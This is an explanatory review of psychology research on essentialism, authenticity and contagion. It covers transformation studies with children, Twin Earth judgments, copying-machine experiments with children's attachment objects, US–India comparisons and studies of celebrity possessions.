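Convention may explain why a whole market prefers originals. Buyers pay more for an original because they expect the next buyer to do the same, and the pattern can last even if none of them sees anything special in the object. In *Artificial Authenticity*, the legal scholar Adler (2023) argues that the art market rests on a "norm of authenticity", which ties a work's value to the identity of the artist. She describes the norm as changeable, often arbitrary and "ultimately a mutually agreed upon fiction".

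Her opening example is a neon sculpture by Glenn Ligon that spells out the word "America". In 2011 the Whitney Museum in New York wanted it for an exhibition, but the Tate Modern in London owned it and it ran on British voltage. Ligon pointed out that the Brooklyn company that had made the sculpture could make another. The Whitney showed the new one under the original title and date, described it as on loan from the Tate, and labeled it an "exhibition copy" in the wall text. The Tate took its own sculpture off display during the show. The copy was presumably destroyed afterward.

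According to Adler, a perfect copy from the Brooklyn workshop would be worth only as much as a neon sign, while a genuine Ligon (a text painting rather than a neon) sold at Sotheby's for $3,973,000. Contagion doesn't easily explain why the Tate's neon sculpture is worth more than the exhibition copy, because the same company made both and Ligon need not have touched either. Their histories differ only because the art world treats one commission as the work and the other as a stand-in.

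The status of a work can also change while the object stays the same. Adler writes that a Warhol's value can go from millions of dollars to nothing and back, depending on whose definition of "real" prevails. She extends the argument to non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are unique digital records that people trade as the authentic version of an image or other file that anyone can copy. Nobody has physically touched an NFT, yet buyers have paid vast sums for them.

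The word "fiction" fits some cases better than others. In 2022 the FBI seized 25 paintings from the Orlando Museum of Art, which had presented them as works by Jean-Michel Basquiat. They would have been worth about $100 million if he had painted them. Convention explains why his authorship would add so much value, but whether he painted them is a question of historical fact. Adler's argument is also about a market, and the ring's owner isn't selling. A convention might still influence her, since people expect spouses to keep the rings they married with.

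### Doubts about the copy

All these explanations assume that people accept the copy as perfect. But participants in an experiment may suspect that it has a hidden defect or that someone is cheating them. Suppose a person values an object at V and doesn't care about its history. If she thinks there is a probability p that the copy has a flaw that would reduce its value to her by L, the copy is worth V − pL to her. She will then prefer the original whenever p is above zero. Researchers therefore can't tell from a simple choice between the two whether she is deeply attached to the original or slightly wary of the copy. They can learn more by asking how much compensation she would want for taking the copy.

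Such caution would be reasonable. Adler mentions a fifteenth-century copy of a Rogier van der Weyden painting that scholars could distinguish from the original only with the help of technology, so the copy was not perfect. The Van Gogh Museum marks its three-dimensional reproductions with an unbreakable seal so that nobody can pass them off as originals.

Participants may doubt that a copy is perfect even when they are told it is. De Freitas and Rips excluded people who failed questions about the story, but a person can remember what the story says about a machine without believing the machine would work. Comparing different objects is more useful, because distrust of the machine should lower the value of all its copies. Rips and Hespos cite a study in which six-year-olds valued a spoon that had supposedly belonged to Queen Elizabeth above its copy, but did not favour a supposedly silver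 spoon over its copy. General distrust of copies can't easily explain that difference.

### Where the predictions differ

Four tests would help to separate the accounts. A ban on resale removes the financial motive but leaves the others. Sterilising an object removes any residue without changing its history. Gradually rebuilding it from new parts removes the material that the admired person touched but preserves the causal chain, although a believer in contagion could reply that the new parts pick up the essence from the old ones. The fourth test is to study young children, who know little about prices or prestige but do have possessions and memories.

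| Test | Hidden essence | Tracked history | Price, memory, ownership, display and convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilising the object | Value falls if people imagine a physical residue, and changes little if they imagine something spiritual | No change, unless cleaning removes marks of the object's past | Little change, unless buyers pay less for cleaned objects |
| Banning its resale | No change | No change | Value falls for people who want it as an investment, but not for those who want it for memory or display |
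| Rebuilding it from new parts | Value falls as the original material goes, unless the essence spreads to the new parts | Value largely survives gradual repair, but may fall if someone reassembles the old parts | Depends on what buyers, experts or family members accept as the original |
| Testing young children | Preference appears early, and extends to other people's belongings | Preference appears once children can follow individual objects and know their past | Preference for their own things appears early, and preference for famous or costly things only after they learn about fame and price |

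## How children and adults classify transformed animals and substances

The essentialist explanation of the ring depends partly on the idea that people classify tigers, gold and other natural kinds more by a hidden nature than by appearance. Psychologists test this idea with transformation studies, in which something changes to look like another kind and people say what it is now.

### The raccoon and the coffeepot

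The best-known transformation studies are in a 1989 book by the psychologist Frank Keil. In one story, doctors shave and dye a raccoon's fur until it is black with a white stripe, and they implant something that makes it smell like a skunk. Children see pictures of the animal before and after the operation and say whether it is now a raccoon or a skunk. Other stories are about artifacts, such as a coffeepot. The doctors saw off its handle and spout, cut a window in it and fill it with bird food.

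The video journal JoVE describes the procedure as a set of sixteen stories for children aged five, seven and nine. Half the stories are about natural kinds, such as animals and minerals, and half about artifacts. An answer scores 1 if the child says the thing has become the new kind, 2 if undecided, and 3 if the child says it is still what it was.

Children of every age said that the coffeepot had become a bird feeder. Five-year-olds were undecided about the raccoon or said that it was now a skunk, while nine-year-olds mostly said it was still a raccoon. When the animal only wore a costume, even three-year-olds understood that it was the same kind of animal underneath. Gelman reports that by four or five, children also deny that a porcupine can turn into a cactus. So five-year-olds don't go by looks alone, although they can be persuaded that surgery has turned one furry animal into another.

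Keil also told discovery stories, in which nothing happens to the animal. In one, a creature that looks and acts like a horse turns out to have the insides and ancestry of a cow. Younger children tended to call it a horse, while older children and adults tended to call it a cow. But children began giving the adult answer at a later age than in the surgery stories, and gave it less confidently. That is odd if they think the essence is something inside the animal, because cow insides should then be enough to make it a cow. One explanation is that a child who hears the surgery story about the raccoon knows from the start what the animal is and assumes that it stays that way, without needing any idea of where in the animal its raccoon nature might be.

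Keil's interviews may have nudged children towards the essentialist answer. Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, points out that Keil's interviewer knew the hypothesis and could question the children freely. In the few transcripts Keil published, conversations about natural kinds also tended to be longer than those about artifacts, which gave children more chances to change their minds. Asplin therefore repeated the surgery stories with a fixed script and an interviewer who did not know the hypothesis. The participants were fifteen seven-year-olds, fifteen ten-year-olds and fifteen adults.

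The scores still rose with age, but they were low. For familiar animals and plants, seven-year-olds averaged 1.02 on the three-point scale, ten-year-olds 1.35 and adults 1.78. If nobody was undecided, the adults chose the original kind only about 39 per cent of the time. Adults gave more essentialist answers, averaging 2.27, when the interviewer asked what kind of young the animal would have. Some participants evidently thought that a raccoon could become a skunk and still have baby raccoons. The groups were small, but these results suggest that not everyone thinks like Keil's older children.

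### Missing insides and an adopted calf

Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, suspected that Keil's task had the opposite fault and underestimated young children. Children had to choose between two identities while looking at a picture that favoured the wrong one. Gelman and Wellman instead asked 31 four- and five-year-olds to imagine something with a part removed, for example a dog without its blood and bones, or a dog without its fur. The children said whether it was still a dog, and whether it could still bark and eat dog food.

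Researchers asked children about seven things whose insides matter, including a turtle, an egg and a car. In 72 per cent of cases, the children said that removing the insides changed what the thing was, compared with 35 per cent for removing the outside. In 92 per cent of cases, they said that it could no longer do what it normally does without its insides, compared with 29 per cent without its outside. With containers such as a jar, they knew that neither the contents nor the label mattered much.

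Young children clearly understand that insides can matter more than looks, but it is less clear that they believe in a hidden essence. The "outside" in the experiments was only a thin layer, such as fur or paint, so children were comparing a shaved dog with a hollow one. They also answered similarly about a book without its pages and a pencil without its lead, although people don't generally think that pencils have a hidden essence.

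Gelman and Wellman's other task, which includes the story of the rabbit among the monkeys, is better evidence because it concerns something hidden that is not a visible organ. In another of its stories, a calf goes to a pig farm soon after birth and never sees another cow. Children predict whether the adult animal will moo or oink, and whether its tail will be straight or curly. They chose the birth species' physical features 67 per cent of the time, and its behaviour, such as mooing, even more often.

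The children might just have been matching the word "cow" with "straight tail". To check, the researchers asked twelve other children whether the newborn animals already had these physical features, and they said yes only 40 per cent of the time. So children seem to expect the features to develop as the animal grows, even when it grows up among another species.

The stories about seeds, such as the apple seed in the flowerpot, were harder. The older children, about five years old, were right about six of the seven seeds on average. The younger ones, about four and a half or less, averaged 4.17, not much better than guessing, but each child answered consistently. Seven of the twelve were right about at least six seeds, and the other five were wrong about at least six. Gelman and Wellman suggest that these five had not yet learned that seeds are baby plants.

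These children were right that a calf will grow up to moo, whoever raises it. On Strevens's minimal account, children can predict this if they think only that something about being a cow causes mooing. The task shows that preschoolers will use an animal's origin to predict features they can't yet see, which is part of what essentialists claim. But the result doesn't show that they think the origin permanently fixes what the animal is.

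### The hummingbird that became a bee

Lance Rips, who later helped develop the causal continuer theory, tested adults on that stronger claim in 1989. In his stories, a bird-like creature comes into contact with toxic waste and turns into something that looks and acts like an insect. It then mates with one of its original kind and has bird-like young. Adults rated the changed creature as more typical of an insect than of a bird, but more likely to be a bird. Researchers have often cited this result as evidence that adults classify animals by something deeper than resemblance.

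Hampton and colleagues noticed that the average ratings of what the creature was likely to be were all close to the middle of the scale. Either most people were unsure, or two groups with opposite views were averaging out. The researchers gave 32 Princeton students sixteen similar stories, such as one about a hummingbird that becomes like a bee. On a scale from 1 (the original kind) to 10 (the new kind), the mutated animals averaged 8.5 for typicality and 4.8 for what they were likely to be, much as in Rips's study. The 4.8 was an average across two groups, with twenty students consistently saying that a mutated animal was still its original kind and twelve consistently saying that it had changed.

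Asking each student both questions may have encouraged them to give different answers, so in a second experiment each student answered only one. Most of the essentialist answers disappeared. In a third experiment, 93 students at the University of Georgia said what each animal was before the change and again after it. Hampton and colleagues expected this direct question to make people less willing to say that an animal had changed kind, but it made them more willing. Half of these students read stories that left out the offspring, and only one student in that half gave essentialist answers.

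| What the students did | Kept the mutated animal in its original kind | Classified it by its new appearance and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rated both typicality and kind | 62% | 38% |
| Rated kind only | 25% | 59% |
| Chose a kind before and after the change | 13% | 80% |
| The same, with no mention of offspring | 2% | 98% |

(The rows that fall short of 100 per cent leave out students whose answers fitted no pattern.)

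The last two rows suggest that the few essentialists took the normal young as a sign that the parent's genes were intact. If they had believed that an animal can never change its kind, the offspring shouldn't have mattered.

Students who said that the animal had changed may have considered more than its appearance. One reasoned that a giraffe's behaviour depends on its long neck, so a giraffe that had lost its neck was more likely to be a camel. In the first experiment, ten of the twelve students in this group referred at least once to offspring or to the cause of the change. Hampton and colleagues conclude that most people classify an animal by a system of linked causes, and will reclassify it if enough of the system changes. They doubt that the students were picking the most useful name for something that now looked and acted like a bee, but their data do not rule this out.

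These results don't contradict Keil's main result, because toxic waste changes an animal's insides and surgery on fur does not. A person can consistently say that the dyed raccoon is still a raccoon and that the mutated hummingbird is now a bee. The experiments do count against the strict view that an animal keeps its kind whatever happens to it. They also show how much the answers depend on the question, since changing the question but not the stories reduced the share of essentialists from 62 to 13 per cent.

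### A purpose in place of a hidden cause

Perhaps people do believe in essences, but of a different sort than psychologists had in mind. The philosophers David Rose and Shaun Nichols proposed in 2019 that people fill the essence placeholder with a purpose. On this view, called teleological essentialism, something is a bee roughly because it is there to make honey. Rose and Nichols adapted the standard tasks, including those that change an animal's appearance and insides and those that ask about its offspring. People's answers tended to follow the animal's purpose.

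Eleonore Neufeld replied in 2021 that the ordinary theory predicts the same answers. If an animal still makes honey, it probably still has whatever causes bees to make honey. People may therefore treat the purpose as a clue to the hidden nature rather than as the nature itself. This is a strong objection because nobody can say what the hidden cause is, which makes it hard to design a story in which the purpose survives but the hidden cause clearly doesn't. Gelman lists teleological essentialism as related to psychological essentialism but different from it.

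### Kinds without essences

Psychologists have also asked whether children think every real kind has an essence. General statements such as "boys like blue" lead children to treat a group as a real kind, and some researchers have thought this also leads them to believe the group has an inborn nature. In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, Noyes and Keil (2020) tested the two ideas separately with 240 American children aged four to nine.

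The children heard sixteen general statements about an invented people, the Vawnsies. Half the children heard biological statements, such as that Vawnsies have freckles on their feet. The other half heard cultural ones, such as that Vawnsies think stones can come alive. The experimenter then described someone with one of these traits and asked whether he had it because he was a Vawnsie. Children said yes 87 per cent of the time, so they treated Vawnsies as a real kind. Finally, they heard about a Vawnsie baby who grew up with an American woman, and said whether the baby would have the Vawnsie traits.

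Children expected the baby to have the biological traits 65 per cent of the time and the cultural ones 27 per cent of the time. The youngest children, aged four and five, did not distinguish between the two sorts of trait. If they had started by assuming essentialism, they should have expected the baby to have both, but they did so only 38 per cent of the time, which is below chance. They seem to have assumed that people learn to be Vawnsies.

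This is good evidence that children can believe in a kind without believing it has an essence. But the Vawnsies are a social group, and Noyes and Keil say young children treat animals as natural kinds from the beginning. Their study limits the theory's scope but does not refute it for animals such as tigers.

Evidence from different cultures fits this division between animals and social groups. According to Gelman, studies consistently find essentialism about animals across the world, while essentialism about groups of people varies a great deal. In the United States, children's essentialism about race increased with age in one study, but in Israel it decreased. In Northern Ireland, children aged eight to ten treated being Catholic or Protestant as part of a person's nature, but mainly if they attended religiously segregated schools. Among the Vezo of Madagascar, adults thought that what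 people do and believe makes them Vezo or Karany (another local group), whereas children tended to treat the difference as inborn, so children don't just copy adults.

Gelman's review also gives a reason why children do better on some tasks than on others. A child who hears that Edith is a cow only has to work out what follows, whereas a child who sees the altered raccoon has to decide what it is from conflicting clues, which is much harder for young children. Essentialist beliefs don't always go together, though. For example, six- to eight-year-olds who learn that a trait is inborn do not conclude that it can't change.

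### Asking people about Twin Earth

Putnam's argument relied on the judgment that the liquid on Twin Earth is not water. Tobia and colleagues gave 600 online participants a version of his story, or a similar one about gold or tigers, and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension questions. Participants could say that the liquid was water, that it was not water, or that it was water in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, not truly water at all.

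Of those who read about water, 25 per cent gave Putnam's answer, 21 per cent said the liquid was water, and 54 per cent chose the mixed answer. The mixed answer was also the most popular for gold (68 per cent) and tigers (42 per cent).

People didn't choose the long, tactful mixed answer only to avoid committing themselves, because its popularity depended on the story. When the liquid also looked different from water and wasn't drinkable, only 15 per cent chose it and 81 per cent said the liquid was not water. In a follow-up, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately. On average, those who read about something that looked like the real thing agreed with both halves, while those who read about something that looked different disagreed with the first. People seem to judge by two standards, one about looks and use and one about composition.

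People use different standards in different contexts. Participants were less willing to call the Twin Earth liquid water when the dispute was about supplies for a university science test than when it was about a town's rule on home pools. The same pattern appeared with salmon whose genes a laboratory had altered to make them grow faster, both among online participants and among 193 graduate students, nearly all from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so carelessness or lack of education is unlikely to explain it.

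Putnam could answer that ordinary speakers leave such matters to experts. Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) examined a related question in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* by comparing Italian chemists with laypeople. Participants rated and described real liquids, from mineral water to tea, instead of judging Twin Earth stories.

The chemists paid more attention to composition than laypeople did. They estimated that liquids called water were 96 per cent H2O on average, while laypeople estimated 69 per cent. Chemists were also more willing to say that such liquids were "only partly water". Laypeople rated "H2O" as a more abstract idea than "water", but chemists rated the two about the same. Yet chemists were just as ready as laypeople to call these liquids types of water. Both groups rated the liquids most central to human life as the best examples of water, and estimated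 H2O content made only a small difference to the chemists' ratings and none to the laypeople's. Chemists apparently use the same two standards as everyone else but give more weight to the chemical one.

Judgments about substances also vary between countries. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a ten-country study by Machery and others, whose cases included a liquid exactly like water except in its chemical structure, and lemons that had become like oranges after an explosion. Indian and Indonesian participants gave fewer essentialist answers than Americans about the liquid but more about the lemons, so neither group was consistently more essentialist. More educated participants gave more essentialist answers, especially about the liquid, so some of what looks like a natural intuition about water may come from chemistry lessons.

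### Kinds, individuals and the ring

The surgery story has only one animal, so children who answer "skunk" and children who answer "raccoon" disagree about what kind of animal it is, but not about which animal it is. If it were a family's pet, the family would presumably want it back whatever they called it. The ring's owner, by contrast, knows what kind of thing both rings are, and her question is which one is hers. So even if everyone agreed with Keil's nine-year-olds, their answers wouldn't show that people believe in individual essences, and Hampton's results don't show that people are indifferent to which individual they get.

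Rings, like coffeepots, are artifacts, and children of every age in Keil's study readily accepted that an artifact could become a different kind of thing. Someone whose grandmother's coffeepot was turned into a bird feeder might agree that it is now a bird feeder and still treasure it because it was her grandmother's. If she thinks that something of her grandmother remains in the metal, her belief must be about that particular object rather than coffeepots in general.

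The duplicate ring has the same insides, composition and purpose as the original but a different origin, so the story of Edith the calf is the closest parallel. Children as young as four give more weight to Edith's birth than to her surroundings, so people learn early to look past what they can see to where a thing came from. Knowing Edith's birth helps children predict that she will moo, but knowing the ring's origin doesn't help its owner predict how it will behave. The owner might be applying a habit that works well for animals to an object where there is nothing to predict, but experiments on animals can't show that she is.

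The studies also suggest being careful about how to question her. If she is asked whether the duplicate is her ring, she might well say, like Tobia's participants, that in one sense it is and in another it isn't, but she can't give a mixed answer if she has to hand one of the two rings back.

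## When and where people prefer the original object

Psychologists have given children as young as three a choice much like the ring owner's, but with a blanket or soft toy. The preference for originals should appear early in life and in very different cultures if it comes from an intuitive belief in essences, but later and with more variation between places if people learn it from markets and museums. Children and adults may also have several preferences with different causes, all of which lead them to choose the original.

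### The copying machine

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) told children that a machine could duplicate anything and offered them copies of real objects. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped matching objects into it (University of Bristol, *Why children love their security blankets*). It had flashing lights and buzzers, and the experimenters first showed it "copying" a block and a rubber animal (Gizmodo, *How Your iPhone and Your Rolex Are Like Blankies*).

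The first study involved 43 children aged three to six. The experimenters first copied a toy of their own, a "stretchy man", and 62 per cent of the children chose the duplicate, according to the account Glenn (2010) quotes in *Significant Objects Meme (18)*. The experimenters then turned to things the children had brought from home. Some children had brought an attachment object, the blanket or soft toy a child sleeps with and prefers to all others, and the rest had brought a toy they merely liked.

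*The Comfort of Childhood Toys and Attachment* (Allan, 2017) reports that four children would not let the experimenters copy their attachment object. Another 18 agreed to the copying, but 13 of them then turned down the copy. Reports of the study disagree about how many children refused the copying. Allan's figures give four out of 22, or 18 per cent, and Jarrett (2013), in *The psychology of stuff and things*, also gives four, but the university says a quarter refused, and Gelman and Echelbarger say most did. Nathalia Gjersoe, who helped run the studies, told Jarrett that the most common response to the idea of taking the copy was "horror". A few obedient children said yes and then burst into tears.

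Children who had brought an ordinary toy were more willing to take the copy. Gelman and Echelbarger say these children tended to choose the copy, presumably because it was new and exciting. The university, however, reports that they had no preference.

The preference is probably real. If the 18 children had chosen at random, 13 or more would have wanted the original about one time in twenty. If the four who refused the copying also count as preferring the original, the chance of a result this lopsided drops below one in a hundred. But because the sample is small, the proportion of children who share the preference could be well above or below what the study found.

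In the second study, which Rips and Hespos cite, six-year-olds often valued an object above its copy if they heard that it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth, but not if they heard that it was silver. Rips and Hespos describe the object as a spoon, but the University of Bristol describes it as a goblet.

### Familiarity, ownership and distrust

A child might refuse a copied blanket simply because she expects it to feel or smell wrong. Gelman and Echelbarger quote a parenting website that advises buying an identical spare and switching the two regularly, because otherwise the child will notice the difference. The University of Bristol describes a girl called Laurel who lost a toy called Mouse. Someone knitted her a copy from a photograph, and she was delighted with it but never became as attached to it. The knitted Mouse was visibly different, so her reaction is little evidence about perfect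 duplicates. Hood and Bloom's machine was supposed to make copies without such differences, though a three-year-old might still expect a new blanket to smell new. Familiarity can't explain the results of the second study, because the children had never seen the Queen's goblet.

Ownership matters to young children even when objects are identical. *Identical but not interchangeable* (2016) reports three experiments with 312 preschoolers, who said that someone whose property had been taken could take it back, but could not take an identical object that belonged to the culprit. Gelman and Echelbarger describe studies in which two-year-olds, shown three identical objects, liked best the one that an experimenter had said was theirs. But ownership alone doesn't explain why the children in Hood and Bloom's study held on to their attachment objects, because they were fairly willing to exchange their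 own ordinary toys for copies.

Adults also seem to feel more for sentimental objects than for other things they own. Scientific American's *Passion for Possessions* describes a study in which 31 adults cut up photographs of sentimental objects from their childhoods while researchers measured changes in the electrical conductance of their skin. The participants showed much more anxiety than when they cut up photographs of valuable possessions with no sentimental value to them, such as mobile phones.

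Children may think that something of themselves is in a treasured object. Gelman and Echelbarger cite a 2015 study by Diesendruck and Perez in which children became more willing to lend a favourite object to a morally bad character after someone had thoroughly cleaned the object. Cleaning doesn't change who owns an object, so this result fits contagion better than ownership. But the children were deciding whether to lend the object, and they might still have refused a clean copy for themselves. Three-year-olds who prefer their own worn toys also expect a researcher to prefer the new ones, so they don't think the old toys are better for everyone.

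Distrust of the machine is harder to rule out. Most of the children took its copy of the stretchy man, so they didn't think it always made bad copies. They also seem to have believed it could copy bodies, since children in a related study by Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom, *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, thought a duplicated hamster had more of the original's physical properties than of its memories. But a child would lose much more if the machine ruined her blanket than if it ruined an experimenter's toy, so even a slight doubt about the machine might make her refuse. The four children who kept their objects out of the machine may only have been afraid that it would damage the objects.

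The Queen's goblet is the best answer to this worry, since the children did not value the silver copy less than its original. The six-year-olds could also have responded this way without believing in essences, if they understood that a machine can copy silver but not a royal past, and thought that such a past was worth something.

### Things that belonged to famous people

Frazier and Gelman (2009) studied how children's interest in such histories changes with age in *Developmental Changes in Judgments of Authentic Objects*. They showed pairs of photographs to 112 children, from preschool to fourth grade, and 119 college students. One object in each pair was authentic, and participants said which belonged in a museum and which they would want to have. Preschoolers thought that objects associated with famous people belonged in a museum. Kindergarteners extended this to original creations,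 and fourth graders to objects with personal associations. At every age, participants distinguished between what belonged in a museum and what they wanted for themselves.

In *How much are Harry Potter's glasses worth?*, Gelman, Frazier and colleagues (2015) asked children aged four to twelve about money instead. Gelman and Echelbarger report that from the age of five, children consistently thought people would pay more for a celebrity's possession than for a matching ordinary object. On average they valued an ordinary flag pin at $98 and President Obama's at $62,657, although a few very high answers could account for the second figure. Unlike adults, the children put no extra value on original creations such as the first teddy bear.

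This order of development gives some support to both views. Children value famous people's belongings before they are likely to know much about the market for memorabilia, as the essence view predicts. But they come to appreciate other kinds of authenticity only gradually, which suggests they learn which histories their culture considers important. Neither study used perfect duplicates, so children may also have been responding to how much they liked the famous person.

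A more recent British study compared good and bad owners to test whether children value famous people's things only for their scarcity. In *Investigating children's valuation of authentic and inauthentic objects*, Hartley and colleagues (2025) asked 67 children aged 5 to 11 to give objects either one star or five. They paired Captain America's shield with one belonging to the experimenter's brother, for example, and Darth Vader's helmet with one belonging to the experimenter's dad.

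Scarcity can't explain why children were less likely to give five stars to an attractive object if it belonged to a villain than if it belonged to an ordinary person. The older half of the children, who averaged about ten, favoured heroes' objects over ordinary people's, but the younger half, who averaged about seven, did not clearly do so. For attractive objects, this difference arose because the older children gave fewer five-star ratings to ordinary people's things than the younger children did, while the two groups rated heroes' things similarly. The younger children's ratings seem to conflict with the finding that five-year-olds put higher prices on celebrities' possessions. But the measures differed, since the experimenters had explained the stars partly in terms of what children like, and a young child might love any shield while knowing that Captain America's would cost more.

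The same children took part in two further experiments. They rated a hero's object made of cheap material as highly as an ordinary person's object made of expensive material, for example Spider-Man's rubber mask and a cousin's gold mask. They rated villains' objects lower if the villain had touched them, but a hero's touch made no significant difference. As in Nemeroff and Rozin's studies of adults, negative contagion was easier to find than positive. That makes contagion a better explanation of why children avoid Darth Vader's helmet than of why they want Captain America's shield.

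PsyPost's *People generally do not believe in ability contagion* describes three studies in which Kristan Marchak and colleagues asked American and Canadian children whether using a celebrity's object improves a person's performance. For example, would someone play better tennis with Serena Williams's racquet than with an identical one? People generally don't believe so. Yet in another study that Gelman and Echelbarger describe, five- to seven-year-olds thought they would become meaner if they received a mean child's heart. Children can think of character as passing from one person to another, but they seem readier to expect this from a heart than to expect skill from a racquet. An interest in history therefore better explains why people value a celebrity's racquet, unless they believe it carries an essence that doesn't affect how people play.

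Children's attachment to their own blankets and their interest in famous people's things also develop at different times. According to *Passion for Possessions*, extreme fondness for particular objects grows between the ages of one and three, levels off between three and four, and drops around six. Respect for famous and historic objects is still growing at that age. If one belief in essences caused both, it would be odd for the attachment to weaken while the respect grew. It seems more likely that children cling to a blanket largely for comfort, which they need less as they grow, and admire a president's pin because of what they have learned about presidents.

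### The United States and India

In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) compared how American and Indian adults value originals and duplicates. They recruited 241 people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do short tasks. Participants imagined that physicists had built a machine that could make an exact copy of anything. Each person read about either a famous artist's painting worth $1 million or one of three objects worth $10,000: a sweater of President Kennedy's, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock.

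Participants estimated what the original and the copy were worth, and rated how much they would like to own each and whether it belonged in a museum. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100.

| Object | US: original | US: copy | US: gap | India: original | India: copy | India: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 76 | 39 | 37 | 70 | 57 | 13 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 79 | 29 | 50 | 60 | 49 | 11 |
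| Dinosaur bone | 84 | 44 | 40 | 73 | 45 | 28 |
| Moon rock | 80 | 49 | 31 | 76 | 44 | 32 |

Americans strongly preferred the original of every object. Indians had much the same preference for the original moon rock, a weaker one for the painting, and no statistically reliable preference for the sweater. Their preference for the original dinosaur bone was somewhat weaker than Americans', but with only about 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

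The Indian participants may not have cared about Kennedy, so in a second experiment with 609 people, the sweater belonged to the participant's favourite living celebrity. Every original was worth $10,000. This time, Indians valued the original sweater above the copy. But their preference for the original was again weaker than the Americans' for the sweater and the painting, and about the same for the bone and the rock.

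Gjersoe and colleagues attribute the pattern to individualism. They argue that people's sense of self extends to the things they own and use, so a sweater or a painting is partly an extension of a particular person. American culture puts more emphasis on unique individuals, so Americans should value such extensions more than Indians do. A bone or a rock is valuable because it comes from a distant time or place, so individualism should not affect how much people value it.

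Gjersoe and colleagues also consider other explanations. A dollar buys more in India, but that should have affected all four objects. Indians might have understood "perfect duplicate" differently, but then they should have treated the bone and the rock differently too. Indians also don't seem to believe in contagion less than Americans do. In one study the paper cites, Hindu children aged four and five were more sensitive to contagion than American children. In another, Indian adults worried about a wider range of transplants from immoral donors than Americans did, including skin grafts and pacemakers.

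The evidence about contagion is also a problem for the essence view. If people valued a celebrity's sweater because something of the celebrity had passed into it, the Indians should have paid the larger premium, since they believe more strongly in contagion, but they paid the smaller one. An essence theorist could reply that the contagion studies mostly measured fear of bad influences, which might not go with a desire for good ones. The bone and the rock are a problem too, because people in both countries strongly preferred the originals, and no admired person's essence could explain that.

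The evidence that individualism explains the difference between the two groups is weaker than the evidence that they differ. The researchers compared countries without measuring how individualistic each participant was, so some other difference between the countries could be responsible. They mention that an American auctioneer found less interest in celebrity memorabilia in Eastern countries, and Americans may have heard more about such sales. The results for the painting also fit the theory imperfectly. Indian participants rated the original only 6 points lower than Americans did but rated the copy 18 points higher, so most of the 24-point difference in the gap between original and copy came from the copy's rating.

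### Blankets in other cultures

Culture also seems to influence whether children become attached to particular objects. *Passion for Possessions* reports that about 60 per cent of Western children become inseparable from a blanket or soft toy, compared with 38 per cent of the Japanese children in a 2003 study by Mieko Hobara. Japanese children often sleep with their mothers into middle childhood. The usual explanation for the difference is that Western infants sleep apart from their parents and soothe themselves with whatever is in the cot. Time away from home may also matter. Allan cites a study of twins in which 35.6 per cent of those in full-day care had an attachment object, compared with 27.3 per cent of those in half-day childcare.

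Culture also affects how people value ordinary possessions. A study of 116 students found a weaker endowment effect among East Asians than among Westerners. East Asians valued their possessions more when asked to write about themselves, and Westerners valued theirs less when asked to write about other people. This is better evidence for the role of individualism than a comparison between two countries, because the researchers changed what people were thinking about. However, the study concerns ownership, and the mugs and similar objects used in endowment studies have little history to care about.

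If attachment objects are mainly a response to sleeping alone, an intuitive belief in essences can't explain why children adopt them, but it might still explain why children refuse a substitute for an object they already have. The Japanese figure measures only how many children have such an object. A child in Tokyo who has one might be as horrified by the copying machine as the children in Bristol were.

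## Contagion and the value of celebrity possessions

In 2024 a buyer paid $24.1 million for a shirt that the baseball player Babe Ruth wore during the 1932 World Series (Chambers, 2025, *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*). The buyer may have wanted something that Ruth's body had touched, something to bring Ruth to mind, or something to resell at a profit. These motives are hard to separate with a wedding ring, because the husband who handled the ring is also the man his wife remembers when she looks at it. They are easier to separate with celebrities' belongings, because most fans have never met the owner and researchers can vary what they tell people about who touched an object and whether anyone will buy it from them.

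### Sweaters, juice and hearts

Much of the early research on contagion studied objects that people avoid. In one study, students turned down juice after a sterilised cockroach had been in it. Rozin, Nemeroff and colleagues also found that adults rejected a thoroughly washed sweater that a homeless person had worn. *Proximity effect in adults' contamination intuitions* explains such reactions as an overextension of correct beliefs about germs, in which people apply a rule about illness to people they dislike.

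Resale price plays no part here, since nobody was buying the juice or the sweater. It is harder to rule out that the objects simply remind people of something unpleasant. A sweater that a Nazi has touched makes its wearer think of Nazis, and washing it doesn't change that. In *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, Chan, Jin and colleagues draw on Fedotova and Rozin to argue that contagion and association are not independent, because imagining an enemy touching a sweater is enough to create an association between the two.

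Heart transplants seem to be a clearer case, because some people expect the donor's character to come with the heart. *Contamination without contact* (Stavrova, Newman and colleagues, 2016) mentions studies in which people were reluctant to accept a healthy heart from some donors. Reluctance alone doesn't show that they expected to change, since a patient might hate to owe her life to a cruel man. The children who thought a mean child's heart would make them meaner did expect a change, but a child who thinks that hearts produce feelings could reach the same answer through mistaken biology. The Indian adults who worried about an immoral donor's pacemaker are better evidence of contagion, because a pacemaker contains none of the donor's tissue.

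Positive contagion also occurs with people who aren't famous. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which shoppers rated clothes less favourably if other people had touched them, but more favourably if the other person was an attractive salesperson of the opposite sex. The shoppers had no shared past with the salesperson, and a salesperson's touch doesn't raise a shirt's resale price. They might still have liked the shirt more because they associated it with someone attractive.

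### Liking, demand and the wish to touch

In *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011) ran three experiments comparing association, market demand and contagion as explanations for the value of celebrity possessions. In the first, 245 participants each named either living celebrities or living people they knew personally. Depending on the participant, the people named had to be incredibly moral, incredibly immoral or a mixture. Participants then imagined owning a sweater, a wristwatch and a pair of gloves that had belonged to these people. They rated from 1 to 9 how much they would like to own each item, how likely they would be to buy it and whether it was worth keeping. They also gave ratings that served as measures of the three explanations.

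| Explanation | What participants rated |
|---|---|
| Association | How much they liked the person |
| Market demand | Whether some people would pay for the item, and whether others would be impressed that they owned it |
| Contagion | How much they wanted to hug the person or shake hands, and to hold the item |

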